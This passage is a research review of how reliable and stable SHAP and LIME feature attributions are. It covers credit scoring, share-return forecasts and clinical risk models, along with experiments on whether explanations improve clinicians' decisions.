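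*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a paper from the consumer finance company Credit Karma, measured how much attribution goes to irrelevant inputs. Each of its three simulated tasks had 5,000 cases and 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. SHAP gave the irrelevant inputs 16% of the total attribution on a linear task, 41% on a non-linear one and 50% on one with interactions. LIME gave them 17%, 62% and 63%. Spreading attribution evenly over all the inputs would have given the irrelevant ones 70–75%.

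Some of this misplaced credit may accurately reflect how the neural networks use the inputs. The networks had an accuracy of 84–92% on new cases but fitted their training data perfectly, so they had probably learned some noise and may have used the irrelevant inputs to do it. Katakam proposes a method that cuts the share of credit given to irrelevant inputs to between 7% and 40% by filtering out directions in which the network's output rarely varies. If the network uses those directions for some applicants, the filter will hide it. On real data about credit card defaults, the five methods ranked inputs about equally well, as judged by how much accuracy fell when Katakam removed the top inputs and retrained the model.

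### Three definitions of importance

These benchmarks define important inputs differently. Cickovic and Serafino count an input as important if it has a large coefficient in the formula for the outcome. Wilming and colleagues require a statistical association with the outcome, and *Causal Pitfalls* requires the input to be a cause of it. The table applies these definitions to inputs like those above.

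| Input | In the best prediction formula | Associated with the outcome | Cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex, if it only shifts the marker's normal level | Yes | No | No |
| Second, less accurate measurement of the same marker | No | Yes | No |
| Account lock that follows a fraud | Yes | Yes | No |

The same attribution can therefore be right by the first definition and wrong by the second, as when SHAP gives weight to the patient's sex. The claim that a method "finds the important inputs" means little unless "important" is defined.

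### Direction and strength

Wang and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by applying the same explanation method to the trained model and to the true formula. They measure strength alignment as the rank correlation between the two sets of importance scores, and direction alignment as how often the explanation and the true outcome move the same way when an input changes. Because both sets of scores come from the same method, a low strength score mostly reflects a difference between the model and the true formula.

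Their 81 simulated datasets had 5,000 cases each and varied in the number of inputs, the correlation between them, and the number of curved and interacting effects. For each dataset they chose the most accurate model from several families. SHAP and LIME usually did well, and SHAP did better on average. In the worst cases, however, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment both fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing. Each increase of five percentage points in model accuracy raised SHAP's direction alignment by about 0.10 on average. Correlation between inputs was the most important property of the data.

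A user with real data can't calculate alignment, so Wang and colleagues looked for a measurable sign that it might be poor. For each dataset, they measured how closely the ten best models agreed in their rankings of the inputs. This agreement correlated with strength alignment at 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a guide, with correlations below 0.1. It is less clear whether averaging the explanations helps, because the main text reports that averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved direction alignment, but the appendix reports that it made it worse.

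The warning sign may work less well in noisy domains. In the simplest of these datasets, the variance of the signal is on average about 330 times that of the noise. For monthly share returns, the ratio is roughly the reverse. Models trained on the same noisy sample can all learn the same chance pattern and so agree on a wrong ranking. The simulations have too little noise to show how often that happens. They also have only one correlated pair of inputs. In a third of the datasets, one input in that pair is an exact copy of the other, so the data could not show which of the two mattered.

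### When is it enough to explain the model?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain a model, not the world, and Wang and colleagues agree. This reply fully answers the criticism about suppressors in a linear model, because the model gives the suppressor weight and an explanation that left it out would be false. Developers need that information to predict what will happen if an input goes missing, and US lenders need it to write adverse action notices.

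Even so, a faithful explanation may be a poor reason to give an applicant. Suppose a lender's model estimates regular income by subtracting bonuses from total income, and that bonuses are unrelated to default. The average applicant earns $45,000, including a $5,000 bonus. Someone who earns $50,000, including a $20,000 bonus, has a regular income of $30,000, $10,000 below average. SHAP would count total income as $5,000 in the applicant's favour and the bonus as $15,000 against. The lender would then give the bonus as the only reason for refusal, although the real problem is low regular income. Reporting the combined contribution of the two inputs would avoid this.

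The reply fails when people use attributions to draw conclusions about the world, which was common in the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed. It was less common in leading journals, at about 16% of papers, but not only careless users do this. Wilming and colleagues point out that the original LIME paper gives the example of a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and can then decide whether to trust the prediction.

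That doctor would be comparing a faithful explanation with medical knowledge, which is the plausibility check described earlier. Suppressors make this check less reliable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that suppressors often conflict with what an expert expects, so a doctor might reject a good model because it gives weight to an input unrelated to the disease. The paper also warns about advice on how to change a prediction. In the lending example, an applicant who gave up the bonus but kept the same total income would get a better score. Giving up the bonus would be sensible advice if it became regular pay, but relabelling it on the form would not change the risk of default.

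## How much do explanations of credit and market models change?

Researchers can use real loan data to test whether an attribution stays the same when it is recomputed, but not whether it is right. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) sorts such tests by whether the researcher changes the input, the model or the settings of the explanation method. Tests of credit models have covered all three. In some, the feature rankings barely changed, while in one, the main reasons given for an applicant's prediction were different on every run.

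### The same applicant and model, explained five times

Hwang and colleagues kept the applicant and the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 reference cases. Two of their datasets concern credit. German Credit has 988 applicants and 16 inputs, and 30% of applicants were bad risks. Give Me Some Credit has 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs, and only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments.

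For each person, the researchers listed the three inputs with the largest attributions in each of the five runs. They then compared the lists for all ten pairs of runs by calculating the top-k overlap (here k is 3), which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share two inputs have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows how often the lists changed for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data and the least stable of the five models in this test.

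| | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 198 | 9,000 |
| Pairs of runs with different top threes | 28% | 49% |
| Pairs of runs with different leading inputs | 4.4% | 42.9% |
| People whose leading input changed at least once in five runs | 8.1% | 67.7% |

On German Credit, most of the changes were among lower-ranked inputs and did not affect the leading one. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading input often changed. Across all five models and three ways of choosing the reference cases, the top three inputs on that dataset changed in 10% to 65% of pairs.

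The attribution values changed very little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall distance between two sets of attributions instead of comparing their order, almost no pair differed by more than the study's random benchmark. The order still changed because many attributions were nearly equal. A bank that monitored only the size of the changes could conclude that its explanations were stable even though its lists of reasons kept changing.

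The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs produced the same top three inputs. Six inputs appeared in the top three at least once. The applicant's number of existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, with an attribution between 0.4 and 8.4 percentage points. This case is extreme, since for the median applicant in that dataset, the same three inputs made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

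### Confident predictions and larger reference samples

Explanations can be unstable for confident predictions as well as borderline ones. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (at most 10% or at least 90%) with borderline ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations of the borderline predictions usually changed more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of the confident predictions changed more for several of the models. A likely reason is that the attributions behind these confident predictions are small and close together, so a slight shift reorders them.

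Since so few borrowers in that dataset got into trouble, most of the confident predictions are probably that the borrower will repay. A lender would approve these borrowers and owe them no reasons. The averages in the table also cover everyone in the test data, so they may overstate how unstable the explanations would be for refused applicants. But the German Credit applicant with the 94% risk shows that explanations for refused applicants can be unstable too.

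More computation reduces the disagreement between explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs whose top three inputs differed fell from 49% to 19% when the number of reference cases rose from 100 to 1,600. On German Credit, the share was still about 9–13% for the two neural networks when all 790 training cases were used as the reference. SHAP was limited to evaluating 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 inputs. More computation alone would not eliminate the disagreement on German Credit, because retraining the model generally caused more of it than rerunning the explainer, as the earlier comparison of seeds showed.

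Replacing the random reference sample with 100 typical cases, found by clustering similar borrowers, made reruns almost identical but the explanations less accurate. A lender that chose its method by stability alone would therefore have picked the less accurate one. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained using the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. This happened because using typical cases changed what SHAP compared each borrower with.

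### LIME settings and errors in the inputs

LIME has a similar weakness because it generates its altered copies of the applicant at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) applied it to a boosted-tree model of Italian borrowers. The consistency of the explanations depended on how closely the copies had to resemble the borrower and how strongly the coefficients were shrunk. When these settings were well chosen, repeated runs gave consistent explanations, with the borrower's credit bureau score and recent unpaid instalments as the main inputs, but poor choices gave the same person a different explanation on each run.

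Applicants' data also contain small errors, such as a rounded income. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, altered each numerical input by a small random percentage and measured how much the explanation changed. Their score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the average change is as large as the original explanation. It gives more weight to the inputs that originally ranked highest. They tested four tree-based models on data about credit risk, customer losses and staff turnover. Stability depended on the model's complexity and on whether they balanced the data by adding synthetic cases of the rarer outcome.

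The score measures the size of changes, so it can miss a reordering of nearly equal inputs, which was the main problem in Hwang and colleagues' results. It also penalizes every change, including those a faithful explanation should show. If a small rise in income moves an applicant across a threshold in a decision tree, the applicant follows a different branch, and the explanation should change too.

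### Retraining on the same borrowers

Two studies of retraining used the same records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan but reached very different conclusions. In the older one, a Bank of England working paper from 2023, Kumar and colleagues trained many neural networks with different seeds and training settings. They kept those with a test accuracy above 78% and compared their SHAP values. The most recent repayment status was the most important input in 34% of the networks and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important in roughly one in ten.

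The paper warns that developers could exploit this variety by choosing the model with the most acceptable explanation. For example, a bank could train 50 networks and submit one in which sex appears to matter little.

However, the 78% cut-off is too low to show that the networks were equally good. In these data, 77.9% of customers did not default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would almost have met it. Some of the networks may have learned very little, and in that case we could learn little from their attributions about the differences between good models.

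In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models with identical settings but different random seeds. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. The credit limit was the most important input in 96 models and the second most important in the other four. An indicator for a two-month payment delay in September ranked second in 93 models. An indicator for an eight-month delay in April ranked last in every model, which is unsurprising because it applied to only two accounts.

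Inputs ranked in the middle moved much more. An indicator that the customer was using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. The journal version of *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* summarises this with Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). W was 0.93 for the top five inputs but 0.34 for six middle-ranked ones.

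For all 79 inputs together, W was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With that many inputs, W is this high even when a typical input moves by about three places between rankings. A shift of three places hardly matters to an analyst who wants to know which inputs the model mostly ignores, but it matters a great deal when a lender gives only four reasons, because an input that moves from third to sixth is no longer among them.

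Lin and Wang also split each month's repayment status into separate indicators, such as "two months late", whereas Kumar and colleagues kept it whole. Splitting it divided its importance among the indicators, which may be why the credit limit came first in Lin and Wang's models. An input's ranking therefore depends partly on how the analyst prepares the data, and retraining a model on the same prepared data would not reveal this.

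Both studies ranked inputs by their importance across many customers. Averaging over people removes much of the variation in individual explanations, so one customer's top reasons could change more often than the rankings Lin and Wang report. Lin and Wang advise lenders not to use unstable inputs in explanations to customers, but US rules require a lender to disclose a principal reason even if it is unstable.

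### Rare defaults and expensive loans

Defaults are much rarer in most mortgage portfolios than in the Taiwanese data. Chen, Calabrese and Martín-Barragán (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, examined whether this rarity affects explanations. They used UK home loans from 2016 to 2020 to create datasets with increasing imbalance between borrowers who defaulted and those who did not. Both SHAP and LIME became less stable as the imbalance grew, and two public credit datasets gave similar results.

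The cause may be the number of defaults rather than their share. In a dataset of 10,000 loans, lowering the default rate from 20% to 1% reduces the number of defaults from 2,000 to 100. That alone would make the errors in a model's coefficients about four times as large, by the earlier approximation for rare defaults.

Some lenders also train models to minimise financial losses instead of errors. A default on a $50,000 loan costs far more than one on a $1,000 loan, so a cost-sensitive model gives it more weight. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones on four public datasets. They found that cost-sensitive training saved money but made SHAP and LIME rankings significantly less stable, especially when defaults were rare.

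A plausible explanation is that a few large loans dominate the training. Suppose 10% of loans are ten times the size of the others, and each loan is weighted by its size. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 loans this gives about 3,300, so the weighted sample provides roughly as much information as a third of the loans weighted equally. The lender may still prefer the cost-sensitive model, even though its explanations are less stable.

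### From one year to the next

Lenders also retrain their models as new data arrive. Using data from 2015 to 2024, John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, trained a new model for each year on all the earlier years. The default rate rose from about 15% to more than 23% over that period. The models predicted weakly, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66.

John compared the rankings of inputs in consecutive years using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. Tau is the share of pairs of inputs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, so between 4% and 12% of pairs swapped places. The overlap between the ten highest-ranked inputs was never below 0.82, so at most one of the ten changed from one year to the next. During the recession covered by the data, income and employment became more important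 and the credit score became less important.

The changes are fairly small for such weak models, though John describes them as a loss of stability. One reason is that consecutive models share most of their training data. The last model was trained on nine years of loans, eight of which the previous model had also used. The data appear to be simulated, since John says they were built to mirror real conditions and calls the recession simulated. Real borrowers might change more or less than those in the data.

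Some of the change may also be correct. If losing a job matters more in a recession, a model should learn this and its explanations should reflect it. John proposes drawing the reference cases from recent borrowers to keep explanations consistent. The adjusted methods reached a tau of about 0.89, within the range of the standard method, so any gain in stability was modest.

### Forecasts of share returns

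There is much less evidence for markets than for credit, even though the signal in market data is far weaker. In an early comparison that included data from a live investment strategy, Man and Chan (2021) applied permutation importance, LIME and SHAP to random forests and found LIME and SHAP more stable. Averaging over more runs reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, and the three methods did not always identify the same inputs as important.

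Kumar and colleagues also tested market models. Using the daily returns of 75 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK shares, they trained two types of recurrent neural network to predict one share's return from the previous returns of other shares. The housebuilder Barratt Developments was the most important input in 12% of the best-performing networks and the least important in 31%. A linear model's explanations stayed consistent when the researchers varied its settings.

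The researchers scored how similar each pair of networks was in its explanations and in its predictions. Each score runs from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar, so the two are hard to compare. Changing the seed lowered the explanation score by 6 to 8 points and the prediction score by only 1 to 4. In their credit test, however, it lowered the explanation score by 4 points and the prediction score by 8.

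The market result may also have a simple cause. Yesterday's returns are usually little help in predicting today's, so a well-fitted network may predict nearly the same small return every day. Networks that do this will make very similar predictions, while their attributions mostly reflect noise.

The linear formula from earlier suggests how unstable market explanations could be. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 1. Together the inputs explain 0.4% of the variance of monthly returns. With 50 years of data on one asset, an analyst would rank the inputs in the wrong order about 43% of the time. Two analysts with separate 50-year samples would disagree about the order 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Data on thousands of shares would reduce these errors, but nobody seems to have measured by how much in explanations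 of a working trading model.

### Which explanations are likely to be stable?

The studies changed different things and measured stability in different ways, so their figures cannot be ranked on a single scale.

| Study | What changed | Whose predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Reference cases | One person at a time | Leading input differed in 4% of pairs on German Credit and 43% on Give Me Some Credit |
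| Kumar and colleagues, credit | Seed and training settings | Many customers together | Repayment status came first in 34% of networks |
| Lin and Wang | Seed | Many customers together | Credit limit came first in 96% of models |
| Chen, Calabrese and Martín-Barragán | Share of defaults | Mortgage borrowers | Less stable as defaults became rarer |
| Ballegeer and colleagues | Cost-sensitive training, share of defaults | Borrowers in four public datasets | Less stable with cost-sensitive training |
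| John | Year | Many borrowers together | At most one of the top ten changed each year |
| Kumar and colleagues, shares | Seed and training settings | Daily returns | One input came first in 12% of networks and last in 31% |

The best guide to whether an input will keep its rank is the gap between its attribution and the closest others, compared with the error in estimating them. This explains why the credit limit kept its place in Lin and Wang's models while inputs ranked in the middle moved, and why small shifts reordered the reasons on the Give Me Some Credit data. It also means that an explanation can be partly stable, so a lender may be able to rely on the first reason listed for an applicant but not on the fourth.

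A large dataset does not guarantee stable explanations, because the reference sample may still be small. In Hwang and colleagues' credit tests, the larger dataset produced the explanations that changed most between reruns.

Predictive accuracy is also a poor guide to how stable a model's explanations are. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) tested the stability of explanations on synthetic and real credit data and concluded that predictive performance alone does not show that a model is reliable. Lin and Wang's models had almost the same AUC, but their rankings of moderately important inputs varied widely. John's models had a much lower AUC, but their rankings changed little from year to year, partly because they were trained on mostly the same loans.

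## Are explanations of clinical risk models reliable, and do they help clinicians?

Medical datasets are often much smaller than those in the credit studies. A hospital may have records of only a few hundred patients with a particular condition, of whom perhaps twenty died. Two equally defensible models trained on so few deaths can predict very different risks for the same patient, and a SHAP explanation explains whichever risk its model predicts.

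### How much can one patient's risk change?

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured how much a model's predictions depend on the sample of patients used to fit it. They used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients, or about 7%, died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors, such as age and sex, then refitted it on many bootstrap samples. When they used all the patients, the refitted models' predictions differed from the original ones by 0.3 percentage points on average. When they used a random subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 3 points. For one patient in this smaller analysis whose original predicted risk was 50%, the refitted models predicted risks from 10% to 80%.

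As with rare loan defaults, the number of deaths matters much more than the number of patients. If deaths are rare, the predictors are uncorrelated and none has a very strong effect, the standard error of a patient's estimated log-odds of death is about

√((1 + z²) / D)

Here D is the number of deaths in the data, and z² is the sum of the patient's squared distances from the average on each predictor, measured in standard deviations. A patient one standard deviation from the average on all seven predictors has a z² of 7. With 21 deaths, the standard error for this patient is 0.62, so an estimated risk of 50% has a 95% interval of about 23% to 77%. With 2,851 deaths, the interval is 47% to 53%. Unusual patients have a larger z², so the estimates are least certain for the patients with whom a doctor may most want help.

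Riley and Collins also tried a sample of 752 patients with 53 deaths, the minimum their sample-size formulas recommend for this problem. The model's AUC looked respectable at about 0.79, but the refitted models could give a patient with an estimated risk of 40% anything from about 20% to 60%. Estimates from a random forest with the software's default settings varied even more. Patients with an initial estimate of 10% received between 0% and 50% after refitting.

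Changes this large must also change the explanation, because a patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the predicted risk and the average. Suppose the average is 7% under two models, but one predicts a 10% risk for a patient and the other predicts 80%. The attributions must add up to 3 percentage points under the first model and 73 under the second. With seven predictors, at least one attribution must change by 10 points or more. The explanation can also change when the predicted risk stays the same, because models in the same Rashomon set can compute that risk in different ways.

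Each model in these tests had a different sample of training patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, also kept the patients fixed and changed only the random seed, training each type of model 100 times on simulated data and on the GUSTO-I data. For neural networks, a patient's predicted risk could vary about as much between seeds as between training samples, although the networks' overall accuracy barely changed.

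Miller and Blume also counted how often two versions of a model would lead to different treatment decisions. If 30 of 100 networks put a patient above the treatment threshold and 70 put the patient below it, two networks picked at random disagree 42% of the time. They warn that explanations may be just as arbitrary, but they did not compute attributions to test this.

In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained a network to keep its predictions close to those of other networks trained on bootstrap samples. On the GUSTO-I data, this cut the average distance between its predictions and the other networks' median prediction from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points without a meaningful change in AUC. The SHAP values of the new network and an ordinary one agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation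 of 0.89.

The improvement in stability is probably overstated. Matijevic and Yau judged the new network by its distance from the same kind of models they had trained it to match. Their ordinary network also seems unrepresentative, because 87% of its predictions fell in the most extreme 5% of the bootstrap predictions. If it were another model from the same procedure, that share would be about 5% on average.

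They prefer their method to the simpler remedy of averaging all the bootstrap models, because those models use the predictors in different ways, which they think makes the average harder to interpret. But an averaged model has its own SHAP values, which equal the average of the individual models' values if all the models use the same reference data. If a hospital based its decisions on the averaged model, these values would describe that model faithfully.

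### Thousands of genes or one dominant predictor

Cancer researchers often have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred patients. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, predicted survival from the activity of 2,000 genes in 15 types of cancer, with 287 to 918 patients per type. They divided the patients into five groups, trained a neural network with each group held out in turn, and repeated this ten times with new divisions, which gave them 50 networks per cancer. They applied six attribution methods to the networks and compared the lists of the 100 most important genes.

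To measure agreement, they used the Kuncheva index, which corrects for the overlap expected by chance. If two lists of k genes, chosen from n genes in total, have r genes in common, the index is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Two lists of 100 genes drawn at random from 2,000 share 5 genes on average (100²/2,000), which gives an index of 0. Identical lists give an index of 1.

Permutation importance had a median index of about 0.02 across the 15 cancers, or about seven shared genes, which is hardly more than chance. DeepSHAP, which combines SHAP with DeepLift, had a median above 0.41 in lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. That is about 44 shared genes, or 0.28 on the top-k overlap scale used in the credit tests.

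The two figures are not directly comparable, because glioma was one of the cancers in which the networks predicted survival well. The networks for each cancer also shared many training patients, so two hospitals with separate patients would probably see less overlap. Even under these favourable conditions, more than half of the genes on one DeepSHAP list were typically missing from another.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure of permutation importance to correlation between genes. Shuffling one gene creates combinations that never occur in real tumours, so the network must extrapolate. Weak signal probably contributes too. Permutation importance is the only one of the six methods that uses patients' actual survival, which the networks predicted poorly. The networks' median concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by survival, was 0.622,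 compared with 0.5 for guessing. With so few patients, the effect of shuffling one gene among 2,000 may well be smaller than the chance variation in the index.

The stable methods also tended to list more genes that were individually associated with survival, so Zuo and colleagues suggest using stability as a practical sign that an explanation reflects real biology. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* (Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur, 2026) shows why this could mislead. The study used hospital records of 5,066 patients with infectious diseases to predict how much each would improve in hospital. SHAP ranked the patient's condition on admission first in every bootstrap sample. Yet when the outcome was simplified to "improved" or "not improved", the model's AUC on the following year's patients was 0.512, barely better than guessing.

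The ranking was stable partly because the model had few inputs and one of them, the patient's condition at admission, mattered far more than the rest. That input was also part of the outcome, which the researchers defined as the change in a patient's condition between admission and discharge. Patients who arrive in fairly good condition have little room to improve, so a model that predicts improvement is likely to rely on their condition at admission. In the cancer study, no single gene dominated, and because many genes vary together, a network could use one in place of another.

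Month of admission and age also kept their positions in the SHAP ranking, but permutation importance gave different results for these two inputs. Some permutation scores were negative, meaning that predictions improved when the researchers shuffled an input. A model can consistently rely on an input that doesn't improve its accuracy, or even reduces it.

These rankings describe whole groups of patients, but a doctor usually wants an explanation for one. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, show that a good average can hide failures in individual cases. On simulated time series, they altered the 15% of data points that DeepSHAP had marked as most important and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell. The average fall was 0.66 on a normalised scale, but in some cases the score hardly changed. Either DeepSHAP had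 marked the wrong points in those cases, or the model's confidence was so high that the alteration made little difference.

### When doctors read predictors as causes

Even a stable and faithful attribution can harm a patient if a doctor uses it to choose a treatment. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by simulating 20,000 hospital patients. In the simulation, diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin, but diabetes was not one of the model's inputs. The model predicted kidney disease well (AUC 0.80), and SHAP ranked insulin as the most important input, even though insulin had no effect on the kidneys.

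For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes and half of those take insulin. Kidney disease affects 30% of patients with diabetes and 10% of the others. A model that knows only whether patients take insulin will predict a risk of 30% for those who do and 12% for those who don't. The average prediction is 14%, so insulin's attribution for a patient who takes it is 16 percentage points. If a doctor stopped the insulin, the prediction would fall to 12%, but the patient's real risk would still be 30%, or higher if the untreated diabetes damaged the kidneys.

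The same simulation produced two other misleading results. Smoking raised the risk of kidney disease by causing high blood pressure, but SHAP ranked it last because the model already had blood pressure as an input. Older age raised the risk in the general population but lowered the model's prediction. The simulation included only hospital patients, among whom younger people were more likely to have kidney disease because older people are admitted for many other reasons. This pattern is real among hospital patients and improves predictions for them, but a doctor might reject the model because it seems to have the effect of age backwards.

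Explanations in published clinical work are sometimes easy to misread in these ways. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a model of heart disease risk whose developers showed clinicians statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The figure describes how the prediction changes when someone enters a lower cholesterol value, a relationship the model learned by comparing different people, but it sounds like the effect of a treatment. Trials have shown that lowering cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease, but the size of the benefit has to come from those trials.

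*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* has a similar problem. It used SHAP to explain which patients' diabetes went away after weight-loss surgery, and it calls frequent eating and snacking "model-attributed determinants" that could help doctors plan care. Snacking may well matter, but the model could give it the same weight if patients with more severe diabetes were taking drugs that increased their appetite. Advice to snack less might then do little for the diabetes. The paper does caution that its SHAP rankings come from a small group at one hospital and should be used only to suggest hypotheses.

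*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that an input with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something nobody measured. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is an example, since asthma was a proxy for intensive care.

SHAP values can also mislead doctors about the model itself. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a doctor sees a plot in which the SHAP value for age is higher for older patients. The doctor may infer that the model would give any patient a higher risk if that patient were older and otherwise unchanged. This inference can be wrong when age interacts with other inputs.

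### Explanations of medical images

Researchers have tested whether even imperfect explanations help clinicians make better decisions. The best-known experiments use images, where the signal is often much stronger than in hospital records. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) distinguishes diagnosis, where the disease is usually already present, from risk prediction, which concerns the future. No entry in a patient's file shows whether they will be readmitted next month in the way an X-ray can show pneumonia.

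Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in nine written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians also saw predictions from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. One, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see heat maps explaining the predictions.

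Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations are supposed to expose this kind of bias. A heat map could highlight an irrelevant part of the X-ray, but most clinicians apparently did not take this as a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

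An experiment with brain scans also found little benefit from explanations. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans three times. They scored 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since the surgeons were reading the same scans for the third time. The review rated this experiment among the more reliable ones. Only eight of the studies it covered (about 16%) had a low risk of bias.

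In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations are still needed because they help people keep control of AI systems, which clinical validation alone cannot ensure. Explanations could do this even if they improve diagnostic accuracy little or not at all, because developers or hospital safety teams might use them to find faults before doctors see the model. But Jabbour and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on busy clinicians to find those faults one patient at a time.

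### Advice based on patient records

Studies of risk prediction from patient records mostly measure whether clinicians follow the model's advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians on decisions about blood products before an operation. They received AI advice in three forms: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical terms.

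Acceptance was scored by how far clinicians moved towards the AI's advice. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six, and the surgeon changes the order to four, the score is 0.5, because the surgeon moved halfway. Acceptance was highest when the SHAP plot came with a clinical explanation, in which someone had put the reasons into medical language. The average usability score, out of 100, rose from 60 for the result alone to 69 with the SHAP plot and 73 with the clinical explanation added, so most of the improvement in usability came with the plot.

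Another experiment found less effect from explanations. Physicians estimated patients' chances of survival from their charts, received advice from one of two AI systems, only one of which gave reasons, and then revised their estimates. They typically moved about four percentage points closer to the advice, and the reasons made no statistically significant difference to the size of the shift. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

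Neither result shows that explanations led to better decisions. If an explanation makes clinicians accept good and bad advice equally often, it helps only if the AI is right more often than the clinician when they disagree. With Jabbour and colleagues' biased models, greater acceptance would have been harmful.

Risk predictions are also harder to check than diagnoses. An expert panel can usually settle whether a patient has pneumonia, but one patient's survival does not show that an estimated 70% chance of survival was too low. A trial would have to compare many estimates with patients' outcomes, with and without explanations. This may be one reason researchers measure acceptance instead.

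### What makes clinicians trust an explanation

Many other studies simply ask clinicians what they think of explanations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations with users of clinical decision software. More than 80% tested post-hoc methods, typically with small groups of clinicians.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are often favourable. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on a heartbeat recording increased their trust in the model. But the researchers asked about selected examples and did not compare the cardiologists' trust with how often the model was right. Heartbeat recordings, like X-rays, can show the problem directly, so the result may not apply to predictions of future illness.

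Clinicians may like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, ten participants remarked that SHAP explanations matched their clinical experience. One approved of a chart because it ranked a familiar blood marker of heart failure first, as the clinician would have guessed. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, though most participants found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation. These clinicians might have been just as pleased with a chart that ranked the expected inputs first but had nothing to do with the model.

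Presentation also affects how people rate explanations. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one input at a time, using both charts and text. Members of the public and medical students said they trusted the simpler method more and understood it better, but much of this seemed to reflect a preference for text over charts. In the heart disease study that made the claim about cholesterol, clinicians gave their highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a SHAP chart of the model's most important inputs across all patients. They found it quick to read, but such a chart doesn't explain an individual patient's risk.

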